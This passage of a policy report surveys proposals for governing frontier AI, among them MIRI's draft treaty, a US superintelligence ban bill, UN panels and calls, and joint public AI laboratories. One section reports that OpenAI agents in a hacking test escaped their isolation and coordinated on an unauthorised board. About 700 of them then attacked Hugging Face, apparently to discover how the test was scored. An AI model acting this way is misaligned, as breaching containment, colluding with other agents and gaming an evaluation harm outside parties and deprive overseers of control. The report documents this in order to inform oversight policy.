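| Amending the text | Any member can block it | The council alone decides |

Scher and colleagues gave the United States and China this position because no agreement would work without them. They estimate that if the United States paused alone, a Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both countries paused but left others free to continue, another country would probably catch up within a couple of years. Taiwan makes most of the chips but could hardly sign a treaty alongside China. It might instead accept inspections through a side agreement, as it already does for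 its nuclear plants.

Because decisions require consensus, either the United States or China could veto a short-notice inspection on its own soil. To compensate, each country would use its intelligence services to do its own verification, and the coalition's staff would have to share everything they learned with both countries. In the book's version, a majority could order an inspection in Nevada over American objections, which would make violations easier to catch but give the United States a strong reason not to sign.

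### From a complaint to an air strike

A country that suspects a violation would first ask for an explanation. The accused country would have 36 hours to acknowledge the request and five days to answer it. The council could then order more monitoring, demand the surrender of chips, call for sanctions or recommend "Protective Actions", which include cyber sabotage, the seizure of chips and military strikes on data centres.

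Except in emergencies, members should try sanctions and an appeal to the UN Security Council before using force. A country that used force would have to explain publicly what it was attacking and when it would stop, and it could not occupy territory. The other members would promise not to retaliate. The attacker would not need permission in advance, since the council would review the action only afterwards.

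This right matters most between the United States and China. The council needs consensus to find a violation, so China could block a finding against itself, and the United States would then have to accept the suspected violation or act alone against a nuclear-armed state. Scher and colleagues cite the bombing of Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025 as a precedent, but Iran responded by keeping inspectors out of the bombed plants. A country whose data centres were attacked might well do the same.

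Protective Actions could also target non-members. Members could not sell them AI chips, and any unauthorised training above the limits would count as an attempt to build superintelligence. A country outside the agreement that trained a new model the size of DeepSeek-V3 would therefore formally qualify as a target, even though anyone can already download DeepSeek-V3. Any strike would still have to be necessary and proportionate. The drafters rely on the right of self-defence in the UN Charter, but the Charter refers to armed attack, and it is doubtful that a training run is even close to one.

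Leaving would also be difficult. A member would have to give a year's notice and use that year to disable or hand over its large clusters and chip-making equipment. It could still be targeted afterwards.

### What people could still use, study and publish

Existing models, including commercial chatbots, could stay in service, and factories could keep making AI chips under monitoring. Developers could build specialised systems for purposes such as medical diagnosis or self-driving cars, and officials could exempt some of these from the training limits.

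Research would face tighter rules, because a cap on compute does not stop models from improving through better methods. The MIRI paper restricts four kinds of work:

- training methods that would make general-purpose AI much more capable or much cheaper to develop
- ways of training across scattered sites, or of evading the limits
- better techniques for manufacturing AI chips
- faster or more efficient chip designs

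Officials would sort this research into a controlled category, which they would monitor, and a banned one. Members would have to stop people from doing, funding, teaching or publishing banned research. The book's treaty is stricter, since it restricts any improvement to frontier methods and all research into kinds of AI other than machine learning.

Neither text contains a separate ban on publishing weights. Models already released would stay in circulation, because Scher and colleagues see no feasible way to prevent their use. A developer could presumably publish a new model that complied with the training limits, but the supply of stronger models, open-weight or closed, would end. The agreement would do little to prevent misuse of models people already have, since removing their safeguards takes so little compute.

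Openness about methods would decline more. A laboratory that found a way to train a language model with a third of the compute could not publish the method, and a professor could not teach it. The closest American precedent is the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, which made information about nuclear weapons secret from the moment anyone created it, even outside government. In 1979 the government sued to stop a magazine from describing the hydrogen bomb, then dropped the case, so the Supreme Court never ruled on whether this secrecy violates freedom of speech.

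### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

In September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed a national ban on superintelligence. Their bill, summarized in *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, would make the ban permanent and pause the development of advanced AI until a new cabinet-level agency had written safety rules. The agency would monitor frontier models and oversee the removal of dangerous capabilities and the destruction of any superintelligence. After the pause, advanced systems would need federal approval before deployment.

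A person who broke the ban could go to prison for up to 20 years. A company could face the "corporate death penalty", meaning a court could force it to dissolve (MeriTalk, *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI*).

| | MIRI's draft agreement | Sanders and Casar's bill |
|---|---|---|
| What is controlled? | Training runs, chips and research | Superintelligence and advanced AI |
| Who controls it? | The United States and China | A new federal department |
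| Who gets access? | Members keep existing models and can buy chips | Users of systems the department approves |
| How is compliance checked? | Site inspections, chip registers, interviews and intelligence services | Federal monitoring of models throughout their life |
| What if a major power stays out? | It fails without either leader, while others face sanctions or force | The American ban applies anyway, and Washington seeks agreements and uses export controls |

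The bill would pause American development without waiting for China, so it faces the six-month problem. Its sponsors want the United States to seek international agreements, but China would have less to gain from negotiating if an American pause were already in force. Still, Congress can pass a national law without other countries' agreement, and an American department with experience supervising frontier models could later carry out part of a treaty.

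According to the *Los Angeles Times* report *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026), the bill was unlikely to pass the Republican-controlled Congress, though employees of leading AI companies had endorsed it. The report dates the bill's introduction to 23 September, while MeriTalk gives 3 September.

### Defining the banned thing

The sponsors have described superintelligence in two ways. Their summary covers AI that can "match or exceed" people across a broad range of tasks, or that a developer could easily modify to do so. The press release, which the Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency* reproduces, describes AI that exceeds people across most domains. A prosecutor could argue that the first wording makes some models already on sale illegal, while the second would let a developer keep going for longer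 and argue about which domains count. Both versions also cover AI capable of disempowering humanity, a capability nobody can safely test directly.

MIRI's draft has a similar definition, an AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity, but enforcement hardly depends on it. Scher and colleagues would rather limit capabilities, but they limit compute instead because nobody can reliably predict capabilities before training. A compute limit is clearer than the bill and fairer to a developer who wants to stay within the law. However, it also bans many models that pose no threat to human survival, including new models no stronger than existing ones that people may keep using.

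### Political will and the cost of waiting

Scher and colleagues concede that neither the US nor the Chinese government is worried enough to sign, but they expect this to change once leaders understand the danger. MIRI points out that a lack of political support is true of many policies "right up until it suddenly isn't", perhaps after a near miss. In the 2026 version of their paper, Scher and colleagues also mention a statement from late 2025 in which tens of thousands of people called for a prohibition.

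That reply assumes that better-informed leaders would share the drafters' view of the risk. In a 2023 survey the drafters cite, 38 per cent of researchers put the chance of an extremely bad outcome at 10 per cent or more if AI came to outperform people at every task. The majority evidently put it lower. A president could take a risk of a few per cent seriously and still prefer safety tests to a halt lasting decades.

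Scher and colleagues also suggest reaching the agreement in stages. The two powers would begin with a joint declaration, then open secure channels between senior officials, exchange confidential reports and notify each other of large training runs. They would negotiate limits only after that. This is a sensible way to build trust, but it may take too long. The 1991 treaty that cut American and Soviet nuclear arsenals followed nine years of intermittent talks, and Scher and colleagues warn that delay would weaken their plan.

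Scher and colleagues would let existing models keep running because, in August 2025, those models did not obviously seem able to do much to help create superintelligence. That assumption may already be out of date. In their September 2026 release, Sanders and Casar claimed that AI models can now automate research to build smarter AI. If that is even partly true, governments would have to police how people use models as well as how they train them, which Scher and colleagues say would require more invasive measures.

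### Policing research

Better algorithms would also undermine the 16-chip limit. If efficiency triples every year, as Scher and colleagues assume, and a model takes 16 chips two years to train today, then two years from now the same chips could train it in about 81 days. Lowering the limit to eight chips would only double that time, and the smaller clusters would be even harder to find. The drafters propose to stop these gains by banning the research behind them, so the agreement depends heavily on that ban.

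They call restricting research "normally a bad idea" but think it would affect few people. The leading companies employ perhaps 5,000 relevant researchers, and only hundreds may be critical to frontier work. Officials from the two powers could interview researchers, monitor their employment and place auditors in high-risk organisations. The book's treaty would also track researchers' whereabouts. Both texts suggest that governments consider treating the deliberate pursuit of superintelligence as a crime against humanity.

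Counting the staff of today's leading companies probably underestimates the task. About 70,000 people attend the main AI conferences. Scher and colleagues also accept that a different approach to AI might need only a few researchers and ordinary computers, and that their agreement would fail if such an approach succeeded. The line between permitted and banned research is also hard to draw. A technique that makes it cheaper to train a model on medical scans may also make it cheaper to train a chatbot, and its inventor may not know this before trying it.

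Legal restrictions would still slow the field considerably, because most researchers want to keep their jobs and obey the law. That could help a lot if the aim is to delay superintelligence by ten years, but it is much weaker protection if, as the drafters believe, building it even once, anywhere, could be fatal.

### Power in the enforcer

Scher and colleagues admit that a government could abuse the monitoring of researchers and central control over chips. They argue that the present course is worse, because a company that built a controllable superintelligence could leave between one and ten people in control of the most powerful technology in history. They would limit abuse by defining officials' powers narrowly, requiring transparency and giving several countries a say.

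The comparison is persuasive only to someone who already expects superintelligence soon. Anyone who doubts that would be accepting definite new surveillance powers to prevent a concentration of power that might never happen. The safeguards are also weakest for other countries, since two governments could amend the agreement without their consent and veto exemptions their hospitals or carmakers might need. India or Brazil would have more say in the book's version, which has elected seats and majority votes. But the United States and China would then have to let other countries outvote them on a technology they lead.

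## The United Nations process and the call by Norway and Finland

Other countries can already outvote the United States and China in the United Nations General Assembly, where every state has one vote. In February 2026 they outvoted the United States to appoint a scientific panel on AI. The panel can only study the subject, and the proposals governments have made since then are much milder than MIRI's treaty. These governments want independent tests of frontier models and have raised the possibility of a new institution, but they haven't agreed on what should happen to a company or country that refuses to take part.

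### From an agency to a panel

In June 2023, UN Secretary-General António Guterres backed an IAEA for AI but said that only member states could create one. He was less specific at Britain's AI summit that November, where he asked for global oversight based on the UN Charter and a "sustained and structured" conversation, according to Global Issues' *At UK’s AI Summit, Guterres says risks outweigh rewards without global oversight* (2023).

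He had recently appointed an advisory body of 39 experts to work out what the UN should do. Their final report, *Governing AI for Humanity* (2024), recommended a scientific panel, a regular policy dialogue, an exchange for technical standards, a network for building skills, a global fund, a framework for AI training data and a small AI office in the UN secretariat. The advisers did not recommend an agency, but they thought governments might need one, with powers to monitor, verify and enforce, if the risks became more serious and more concentrated.

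Their best argument for using the UN was that other international AI initiatives leave out many countries. They looked at seven of these initiatives, including agreements among the G7 and the OECD countries, and found that seven countries had joined all of them and 118 had joined none. A few exporting states may be able to restrict chips on their own, but a model trained in California can cause damage in any of those 118 countries.

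### What the Panel and the Dialogue can do

Governments promised a panel and a dialogue on AI in the Pact for the Future, a UN declaration of September 2024, and the General Assembly settled the terms a year later. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 members, who serve for three years in a personal capacity. No more than two may come from the same country or organisation. The Secretary-General nominates the members and the Assembly appoints them. In *Secretary-General's Press Conference on the Independent International Scientific Panel on Artificial Intelligence*, Secretary-General Guterres said his nominees came from every region. The Associated Press reported that the Assembly voted 117 to two, with only the United States and Paraguay opposed. The US delegate called the Panel an overreach of the UN's mandate.

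Each year the Panel summarises existing research on the benefits and risks of civilian AI, and it can add shorter briefs on particular topics. The Assembly wants the Panel's reports to be "non-prescriptive", so members can report that a safeguard fails but cannot recommend that governments require a better one. They have no right to enter a laboratory or see a company's test results. When they published a brief on the loss of human control in September 2026, Guterres encouraged AI companies and national safety institutes to engage with the Panel, according to WAM's *Guterres welcomes global call to control frontier AI models* (2026). The companies hold much of the best evidence about closed models but are free to decline. For open-weight models, the Panel can use what outside researchers publish.

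The Global Dialogue on AI Governance is a yearly meeting where governments, companies and researchers discuss the Panel's findings. It cannot adopt binding rules. The first took place in Geneva in July 2026. A few days earlier, the Panel's co-chairs, the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and the Filipino journalist Maria Ressa, had presented a preliminary report at the United Nations' *Press Conference with the Co-Chairs of the Independent Scientific Panel* (2026). Guterres later summarised the report as saying that guardrails "are trailing capabilities" (Radio Generation, *UN chief warns AI development is outpacing safety regulations*).

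The July meetings otherwise produced requests and ideas. Guterres wanted countries to align how they test systems, measure risk and assign responsibility, according to the United Nations record of his speech. He also asked companies to prove that systems open to children are safe, L'Orient Today reported. Costa Rica made a more practical suggestion, which a United Nations transcript records as "minimal viable interoperability". Countries would agree on shared terms, comparable risk categories and compatible incident reports before the next Dialogue, and later they could recognise each other's tests and certificates. For example, if Singapore had tested whether a model helps with hacking, Costa Rica could rely on the result, but only if both countries meant the same thing by "high risk". This would spare a small country from building a laboratory it can't afford.

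Attendance may have been the most important result. Guterres later said that 111 of the participating countries had never taken part in any discussion on AI, according to allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026).

### The breach of Hugging Face

That same month, some of OpenAI's AI agents broke into Hugging Face during a test of their hacking ability. METR, which evaluates AI agents, investigated and reported in August that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack. METR thought the attack's main aim was to find out how the test was scored. Common Dreams' *Facing Up to the Existential Risk of Unaligned AI* notes that the attack went on for days and that nobody knew until Hugging Face raised the alarm. OpenAI,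 Anthropic and Google then reported other hacking incidents involving their models, and in September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slower development worldwide.

Until then, diplomats had mostly discussed loss of control as something that might happen. Now one company's system had attacked another company without instructions to do so. Amandeep Singh Gill, the UN's envoy for digital technology, gives these incidents as the reason for the special summit the UN held in November. In an interview with Goldberg, in *A Summit in Barbados Offers an Opportunity for Global Cooperation*, he said that 135 countries mentioned AI in their speeches to the General Assembly in September, up from close to 50 in 2025 and three in 2017. (A mention is not necessarily a worry, since leaders also like to praise AI.)

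Most proposals require developers to test a model before releasing it, but the breach resulted from a test. Rules that apply only at release would have come too late to protect Hugging Face, so regulators would also need to check how companies contain models during testing.

### The text of the Norwegian–Finnish call

On 21 September, Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, and Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, launched a one-page appeal at UN headquarters. *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026) lists 22 names from 20 countries and the European Commission, including the leaders of Germany, Canada, Kenya and Singapore. The United States, China, Britain and France were not on this first list. By the eve of the November summit, Gill counted 32 states and the Commission, according to HeadTopics' *UN Secretary-General to Host AI Safety Summit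 in Barbados*.

The signatories make one request each to companies, governments and the members of the UN.

The request is for companies to develop transparent safety protocols, with "mandatory pre-deployment testing" and independent evaluation by evaluators with "sufficient access to assess risks". Companies would write these protocols themselves and could drop the testing rule, so testing would be mandatory in the ordinary sense only if governments passed laws. "Sufficient access" also leaves a lot to negotiate. An evaluator who can only send questions through an API may miss a dangerous ability that appears after fine-tuning, while one who has the weights can look for it but could also leak them.

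Governments and regional organisations should coordinate their standards and share reports of serious incidents. They should also make sure that countries in every region have access to scientific expertise and "trusted evaluation". This part could help most signatories soonest, since they have no frontier developer to regulate. HeadTopics cites World Bank figures of 500 incident response teams in high-income countries and six in low-income countries.

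Norway and Finland called on UN members to build on existing mechanisms and "explore creating" an institution that can set standards, enable verification and convene states when models cross capability thresholds. Støre compared it to the IAEA, according to Anews' *Norway, Finland propose international body to oversee AI development* (2026), but the appeal's wording would also fit a much weaker body. One that enables verification without carrying it out might only accredit national testers or publish methods for them. Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) notes that the appeal sets no thresholds and creates neither an agency nor a testing regime. Guterres endorsed the idea the same day in nearly the same words.

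Convening states is the most original of the three functions, and the hardest to make work. It depends on someone noticing that a model has crossed a threshold, and at present that is usually the developer. OpenAI warned in early August that Astra might reach its "Critical" level, confirmed this on 1 September and began releasing the model two days later. If the confirmation had triggered the meeting, ministers would have had two days to travel, read the evidence and agree on a response. Under the Norwegian–Finnish proposal, they would still have had no power to delay the release. Calling the meeting at the first warning would have given them almost four weeks, but this approach would also lead to meetings about models that turn out to be harmless.

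The signatories don't mention open-weight models. Testing before deployment would presumably cover them, but a meeting called after the weights had been released could only discuss how to defend against the model.

Norway will also make frontier AI safety its main priority when it chairs Nordic and Baltic cooperation on digital policy in 2027, according to Nordic Defence Sector's *Norway to put frontier AI safety first as Nordic digital chair* (2026).

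### Companies sign in Paris

France had stayed off the September list, but on 9 November President Emmanuel Macron brought together about 50 participants in Paris and by video. They included leaders from eight other countries, the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, and the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and the French developer Mistral AI. The meeting produced the Paris Call for AI Security, which both governments and companies signed. The first states to sign were Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, Norway and the Netherlands, according to Al Bayan's *ماكرون يدفع نحو تشديد الرقابة على الذكاء الاصطناعي*. Japan, Britain and Sierra Leone attended but were not among the first to sign. Just before the 23 November summit, Gill counted 17 states and 10 developers. At the summit, Macron spoke of 18 heads of state and government and 11 AI leaders.

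ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas para impulsar la seguridad* (2026) gives the fullest account of the commitments. All signatories will work on a common way to evaluate advanced models, focusing on hacking, loss of control, and nuclear, radiological, biological and chemical weapons. They will use the international network of government AI institutes and publish the non-sensitive results in a standard format in a public repository. They also promise better early warnings and incident reports, and will study whether a special mechanism for international cooperation is needed.

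If the repository had existed in June, with comparable results for every leading model, outsiders could have judged whether Fable 5 was unusually dangerous without relying on Anthropic's own tests. Its usefulness depends heavily on who decides which results are sensitive, because a developer has commercial reasons to classify an embarrassing result as a security risk.

Developers also promise to disclose known risks, give qualified independent experts access to their models, strengthen internal oversight and build in ways to interrupt a model's operation. The last promise has little practical effect for open-weight models, which include many of Mistral's.

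Governments promise secure channels for whistleblowers and clearer liability for large-scale harm, including harm across borders. If an American company's agents destroyed the records of a hospital in Oslo today, it would be unclear which country's courts could hear the case, whether the hospital had to prove negligence, and whether the company or its customer should pay. A voluntary declaration can't settle these questions, so governments would have to change their laws or negotiate a convention.

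The French presidency's communiqué sets no timetable or penalties, according to Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026). Japan's prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, stressed after the meeting that states could take different approaches to monitoring models. Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, wanted to give AI a prominent place in his country's 2027 G20 presidency.

### Guterres's one-year deadline

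The UN and Barbados held their special summit in Bridgetown on 23 November. Arab News' *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year* reports that Guterres called on member states to develop "within the next year" a multilateral framework for managing AI risks, with independent and credible oversight. At the closing press conference, he described the summit's appeal more cautiously as a call to "begin discussions" on such a framework, which governments could do without agreeing to one.

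Under the framework, countries would share safety measures, testing methods, basic transparency rules and information about serious incidents and near misses. Independent evaluators would examine advanced models. Gill told Goldberg that this would not amount to uniform global regulation, and HeadTopics reports that he said it would be neither a treaty nor a regulation. He also wants the framework to cover less advanced AI, because even a fairly weak system can do harm if a hospital or police force uses it without understanding its limits. This broader scope makes the framework relevant to far more countries than a frontier agency would be, but makes a one-year deadline harder to meet.

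The meeting's closing document, the Bridgetown Call to Action on AI Safety for Humanity, is mostly about investment in poorer countries. Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026) mentions a proposal for shared regional pools of chips, and Guterres wants a global fund for AI skills and equipment. Berliner Zeitung's *Größter Machttransfer in der Geschichte der Menschheit* describes the Call to Action as a political appeal without firm funding.

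Two speakers were more willing to talk about enforcement. Macron argued that companies should have to accept the principles of the Paris Call before they could sell in a market. Barbados's prime minister, Mia Mottley, thought that a frontier laboratory should pay compensation if its agent hacked a Barbadian bank, and that her government should have a "kill switch" to cut off a model in an emergency. She wants the right to stop using a model to be a condition of purchase. Such a switch would help if a model Barbados had bought malfunctioned, but it wouldn't stop an agent attacking from abroad, because an agent can attack a country that isn't a customer. Her demand for compensation is more relevant to that case.

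| | Norwegian–Finnish call | Paris Call | Guterres's framework |
|---|---|---|---|
| What is controlled? | Frontier models, before release and at capability thresholds | Tests, incident reports and liability for advanced models | Risks from AI in general, with independent tests of advanced models |
| Who controls it? | Companies and governments, perhaps later a UN institution | Developers and national governments | National authorities, with oversight of a kind still to be decided |
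| Who gets access? | All regions get testing expertise | The public gets non-sensitive test results | Every country gets help with testing |
| How is compliance checked? | Independent evaluators | Outside experts and whistleblowers | Comparable tests and independent oversight |
| What if a major power stays out? | No answer | No penalty, though Macron suggests limits on market access | No answer |

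Guterres leaves office at the end of December, and in late November governments had not chosen his successor. He said he would advise his successor to make the framework a priority, according to HeadTopics' *UN chief Guterres calls for global AI risk management framework*. The Dialogue meets again in New York in May 2027, Switzerland holds an AI summit in June, and the G20 leaders meet in Manchester in December, just after Guterres's deadline.

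None of these efforts covers military AI. The Panel studies only civilian uses, and the organisers kept military uses off the agenda in Bridgetown, though Guterres repeated there that he wants a ban on autonomous weapons. Separate talks on such weapons have gone slowly, and governments recently extended them to 2028. A state could avoid civilian rules by moving a project into its armed forces, as it could under the certification scheme of Trager and colleagues.

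### Washington and Beijing

The US government rejects the principle behind the UN process. In September 2025 Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, told the Security Council that the United States rejected all efforts by international bodies to assert "centralized control and global governance of AI". He repeated this in New Delhi in February 2026. A year earlier, the United States and Britain had declined to sign the declaration of an AI summit in Paris, though 61 countries, including China, supported it. Aktuálně.cz's *USA a Británie na summitu v Paříži nepodepsaly deklaraci o umělé inteligenci* reports that Vice President J. D. Vance warned there against rules that could limit AI's development.

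The United States nevertheless keeps attending meetings. Bessent joined Macron's in November, and the US government planned to send a senior diplomat to Bridgetown. The American companies Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI have gone further than their government by signing the Paris Call, so other countries can now obtain promises from the main developers without the US government's signature. The weakness of this arrangement is that the US government can overrule a company overnight, as the order of 12 June showed.

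Trump's alternative is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which he and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed on 29 September. The Associated Press reported that the companies agreed to internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but no court can enforce it. The Brussels Times' *UN chief calls for independent oversight of AI risks* describes it as mainly self-regulation. Trump said he would appoint someone to oversee the accord. In early October, according to Gizmodo, he named Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, to head a new "Super Intelligence Force".

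The United States also prefers to deal with China directly. After Trump met President Xi Jinping in September, Washington announced a channel for AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", which Beijing calls the China–U.S. AI Dialogue. Axios reported that the next exchange was due by November. An incident channel could help in a case like the Hugging Face breach. If 700 American AI agents broke into a Chinese company, Beijing might take it for a state attack, and a quick call could explain that a test had gone wrong. But the channel would not prevent the breach, and it would not provide a contact for a third country whose bank was attacked.

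In Shanghai in July 2025, Chinese Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, and China offered to host its headquarters in the city. As China described it, members would coordinate their development plans, rules and technical standards, with particular attention to poorer countries. This overlaps with what the UN already offers, but China would have more influence over the new organization. A government in Africa or South-East Asia might well join both if the new organization provided models and chips and the UN provided guidelines. Developers risk facing two sets of standards, with safety tests recognized under only one of them.

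Berliner Zeitung reports that Gill and co-author Renata Dwan have pointed out that neither the United States nor China backed earlier central safety initiatives. China's record is somewhat better than that suggests. Both countries signed the declaration at Britain's 2023 summit, and China also signed the one in Paris in 2025. Those declarations required very little of them, and after Bridgetown, the newspaper found no evidence of a commitment from either country.

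### From appeals to obligations

| Status in late November 2026 | Measures |
|---|---|
| Binding law | The EU's AI Act, for developers that offer models in the European Union |
| Existing UN bodies that can only advise or discuss | The Scientific Panel and the Global Dialogue |
| Voluntary promises | The Paris Call and the White House accord |
| Talks between two governments | The US–China dialogue and incident channel |
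| Appeals and proposals | The Norwegian–Finnish call and the institution it suggests, Guterres's framework, and China's organisation |

The AI Act already requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to evaluate them, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents to the European Commission. A model is presumed to be in this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP. Some of what Norway and Finland ask of companies is therefore a legal duty, but only for models that reach the European market.

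The UN could create the institution over American opposition. The General Assembly can set up a body by majority vote, as it did with the UN Environment Programme in 1972, and it appointed the Panel despite the two votes against. But an Assembly resolution cannot compel Anthropic or DeepSeek to admit an evaluator. Access would require a treaty that the company's home country had ratified, a national law or the company's consent. Without the United States and China, a UN institution could still usefully test open-weight models, collect incident reports and train officials, but it could examine the strongest closed models only by invitation.

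Macron's suggestion about market access is the most promising way round this, because a country can set conditions for its own market without others' permission, though France would need the rest of the European Union to agree, since trade rules are made jointly. A company that would ignore a UN resolution might accept an independent evaluation to keep its European customers. Barbados has no such leverage alone and would have to join a group of buyers large enough for a laboratory to notice their withdrawal. The threat can also hurt the countries that make it. If the developer refuses, their own hospitals and security teams lose the model, while Chinese open-weight models remain available for anyone to download.

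## A publicly funded international laboratory

If countries had a frontier model to fall back on, they could threaten to shut a developer out of their markets with less risk to their hospitals. Few can afford to build one, so several groups want governments to pool their money, chips and researchers in a joint laboratory. Some expect the laboratory to share its science with everyone, while others want it to compete with the American and Chinese companies or even replace them. Seven European governments launched a modest version in Paris on 2 December 2026.

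### What people mean by a "CERN for AI"

The most popular name for such a laboratory, "CERN for AI", is older than ChatGPT. According to The Decoder's *Europe's €200 billion AI bet signals a new era*, Jörg Bienert of the German AI Association called for a European CERN for AI in 2021, when the association was worried about dependence on American models. In July 2024 Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, proposed a European AI Research Council that would pool resources much like CERN (The Next Web, *CERN for AI may be the EU’s ‘last chance’*, 2024). The following year she described the Commission's planned AI gigafactories, which are large data centres, as "akin to a CERN for AI", according to Evertiq's *EU to mobilise €200 billion for AI development*.

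The Commission's scientific advisers wanted a facility that would give academics more computing power and data. Science|Business reported that critics found the plan too narrow and too scattered across Europe, and said it lacked a concrete budget. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, uses the same name for something far more restrictive. According to Wasil, he means a joint project for the last few years of work towards artificial general intelligence (AGI), which is roughly AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can. Ian Hogarth, who later chaired Britain's AI Safety Institute, had proposed a similar "Island", a highly secure site that would be the only place where anyone could do such research.

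The proposal with a budget comes from the International Center for Future Generations, the Brussels think tank that proposed tiered release of open models. Its *CERN for AI*, published in September 2024 under the organisation's earlier name, proposes spending 30 to 35 billion euros over three years to secure competitive computing power. The laboratory would pursue trustworthy AI through several research bets at once. *Building CERN for AI* (Petropoulos, Pataki and colleagues, 2025) models the organisation of this work on DARPA. Programme managers there have wide freedom to back risky projects and drop the ones that fail, which is quite different from how a physics laboratory plans one accelerator for decades.

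### Three other designs

In September 2025 Joshua Tan, Brandon Jackson, Robin Berjon and Diane Coyle proposed an "Airbus for AI", an international laboratory that would combine public and private partners. As Public AI's *An Airbus for AI* (2025) explains, no European company could match Boeing in the 1960s, so France and Germany, later joined by Spain and Britain, built an aircraft maker together. The laboratory's members might include Canada, Japan, Australia, Singapore and South Korea. Public AI argues that such countries already spend billions on AI, but mostly on small start-ups or large industrial alliances that leave them with little shared capacity.

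Hatz and Andersson Lipcsey made a similar case in *Access is Not Safety* (August 2026) for a partnership of "bridge powers", their term for mid-sized economies that cannot build frontier models alone. A few countries would start by sharing costs and decisions, and others could join once the partnership worked smoothly. Each would contribute the resources it had, so Sweden could offer low-carbon electricity, researchers and investors, while another member might have more chips or specialised data.

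Until recently such a partnership would have needed one enormous data centre. Chips that train a model together have to combine their adjustments to the weights, which is slow over long distances. For a model with 100 billion weights at two bytes each, a site has to send 200 gigabytes, which takes 16 seconds over a link that carries 100 gigabits a second. If each training step takes 10 seconds and the sites combine their results after every step, the chips spend most of their time waiting. But if each site trains its own copy for 500 steps before the sites average their copies, the chips wait only 16 seconds for every 5,000 seconds of training.

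These methods, known as distributed training, would let a data centre in Sweden and another in Spain work on the same model. Hatz and Andersson Lipcsey admit that nobody has yet demonstrated the most attractive newer techniques at the scale of the largest frontier models. They also note that pooling chips doesn't increase their number. Europe has about a tenth as much working AI compute as the United States, and on current plans a large gap will remain through 2030.

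Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis's *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (2023) makes the proposal closest to Hogarth's island. It would give a single institution the exclusive right to develop advanced AI. The institution's members would stop everyone else from developing it through a worldwide moratorium, but companies could still build narrow AI, meaning systems for particular tasks. *We can prevent AI disaster like we prevented nuclear*, shared on the Effective Altruism Forum, presents MAGIC as a way to take AGI away from private firms.

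| | CERN for AI | Airbus for AI | Bridge powers | MAGIC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Members | The EU, perhaps with Britain, Canada and Switzerland | European countries and others from Canada to South Korea | A few mid-sized economies, then more | Any state that signs |
| Funding | €30–35 billion over three years | Public and private, no figure | Shared costs, no figure | Member states jointly |
| Compute | Machines that can compete with the leaders' | Shared open infrastructure | Members' data centres, linked for training | A secure facility with no lawful rival |
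| Governance | Fast decisions under democratic oversight | Coordination among democratic governments | Members share the key decisions | An international body with a monopoly |
| What is published? | Sensitive research stays in-house | Openness is a founding aim | Left open | Probably little |
| Who may use the results? | European industry and public bodies above all | Meant as a public good | Members have guaranteed access | Signatories share the benefits |
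| How is compliance checked? | Outsiders take on no duties | Outsiders take on no duties | Outsiders take on no duties | Members must detect secret projects elsewhere |
| What if a major power stays out? | It goes ahead | It goes ahead | It goes ahead | The monopoly fails |

### Shared science or a rival company

The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (November 2025) cites CERN and Airbus as precedents for a bridge-power partnership. Both show that governments can build something together that none could build alone, but they have little else in common.

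CERN has no customers, and its founding convention requires it to publish its results and bars it from military work. Physicists in countries that don't fund CERN can read its findings, and nobody loses money if an American laboratory uses them. Airbus, by contrast, sells aircraft, guards its designs and measures its success by the orders it takes from Boeing. The United States helped pay for CERN's largest accelerator, but it spent much of the period from 2004 to 2021 fighting European subsidies for Airbus at the World Trade Organization.

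An AI laboratory has to choose between the CERN and Airbus approaches as soon as it trains something useful. If it publishes the weights, users keep the model even if the partnership collapses, but rivals can copy it too. The laboratory would then struggle to recover its costs, and taxpayers would have to pay for every successor. If it keeps the weights and sells access, it needs a sales force, customer support and a product that can compete with closed American models and Chinese ones that anyone can download. Public AI uses the Airbus name but proposes open infrastructure, which is closer to CERN. That combination can work if governments fund it as a public service and don't expect it to become profitable.

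Airbus is also a discouraging precedent because it took so long to catch up with Boeing. It first delivered more airliners than Boeing in 2003, more than 30 years after its founding. Airbus could succeed at that pace because an airliner stays in service for decades, but a frontier model may be out of date within a year.

A joint laboratory could be useful without building the world's best model. A hospital that lost access to its American model could usually manage with a substitute six months behind the leader. Chinese open-weight models are already roughly that close, but their publishers may stop releasing new ones. The strongest argument for a joint laboratory is therefore that its members could count on getting the next model.

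### What became of the European Frontier AI Initiative

The European Commission announced the European Frontier AI Initiative in October 2025 and launched it at a summit in Berlin that November, according to the Commission's *Calling experts! European Expert Forum on Frontier AI*. France and Germany, its main national backers, promised the world's best-funded non-profit of its kind, which would hand successful projects to private investors. The Centre for Future Generations welcomed the plan in *Frontier AI initiative* and expected operations to begin in the first quarter of 2026. In January, Bertuzzi (2026) gave the launch date as late March in *Europe’s planned pioneering AI lab attracts backing of 30 researchers*.

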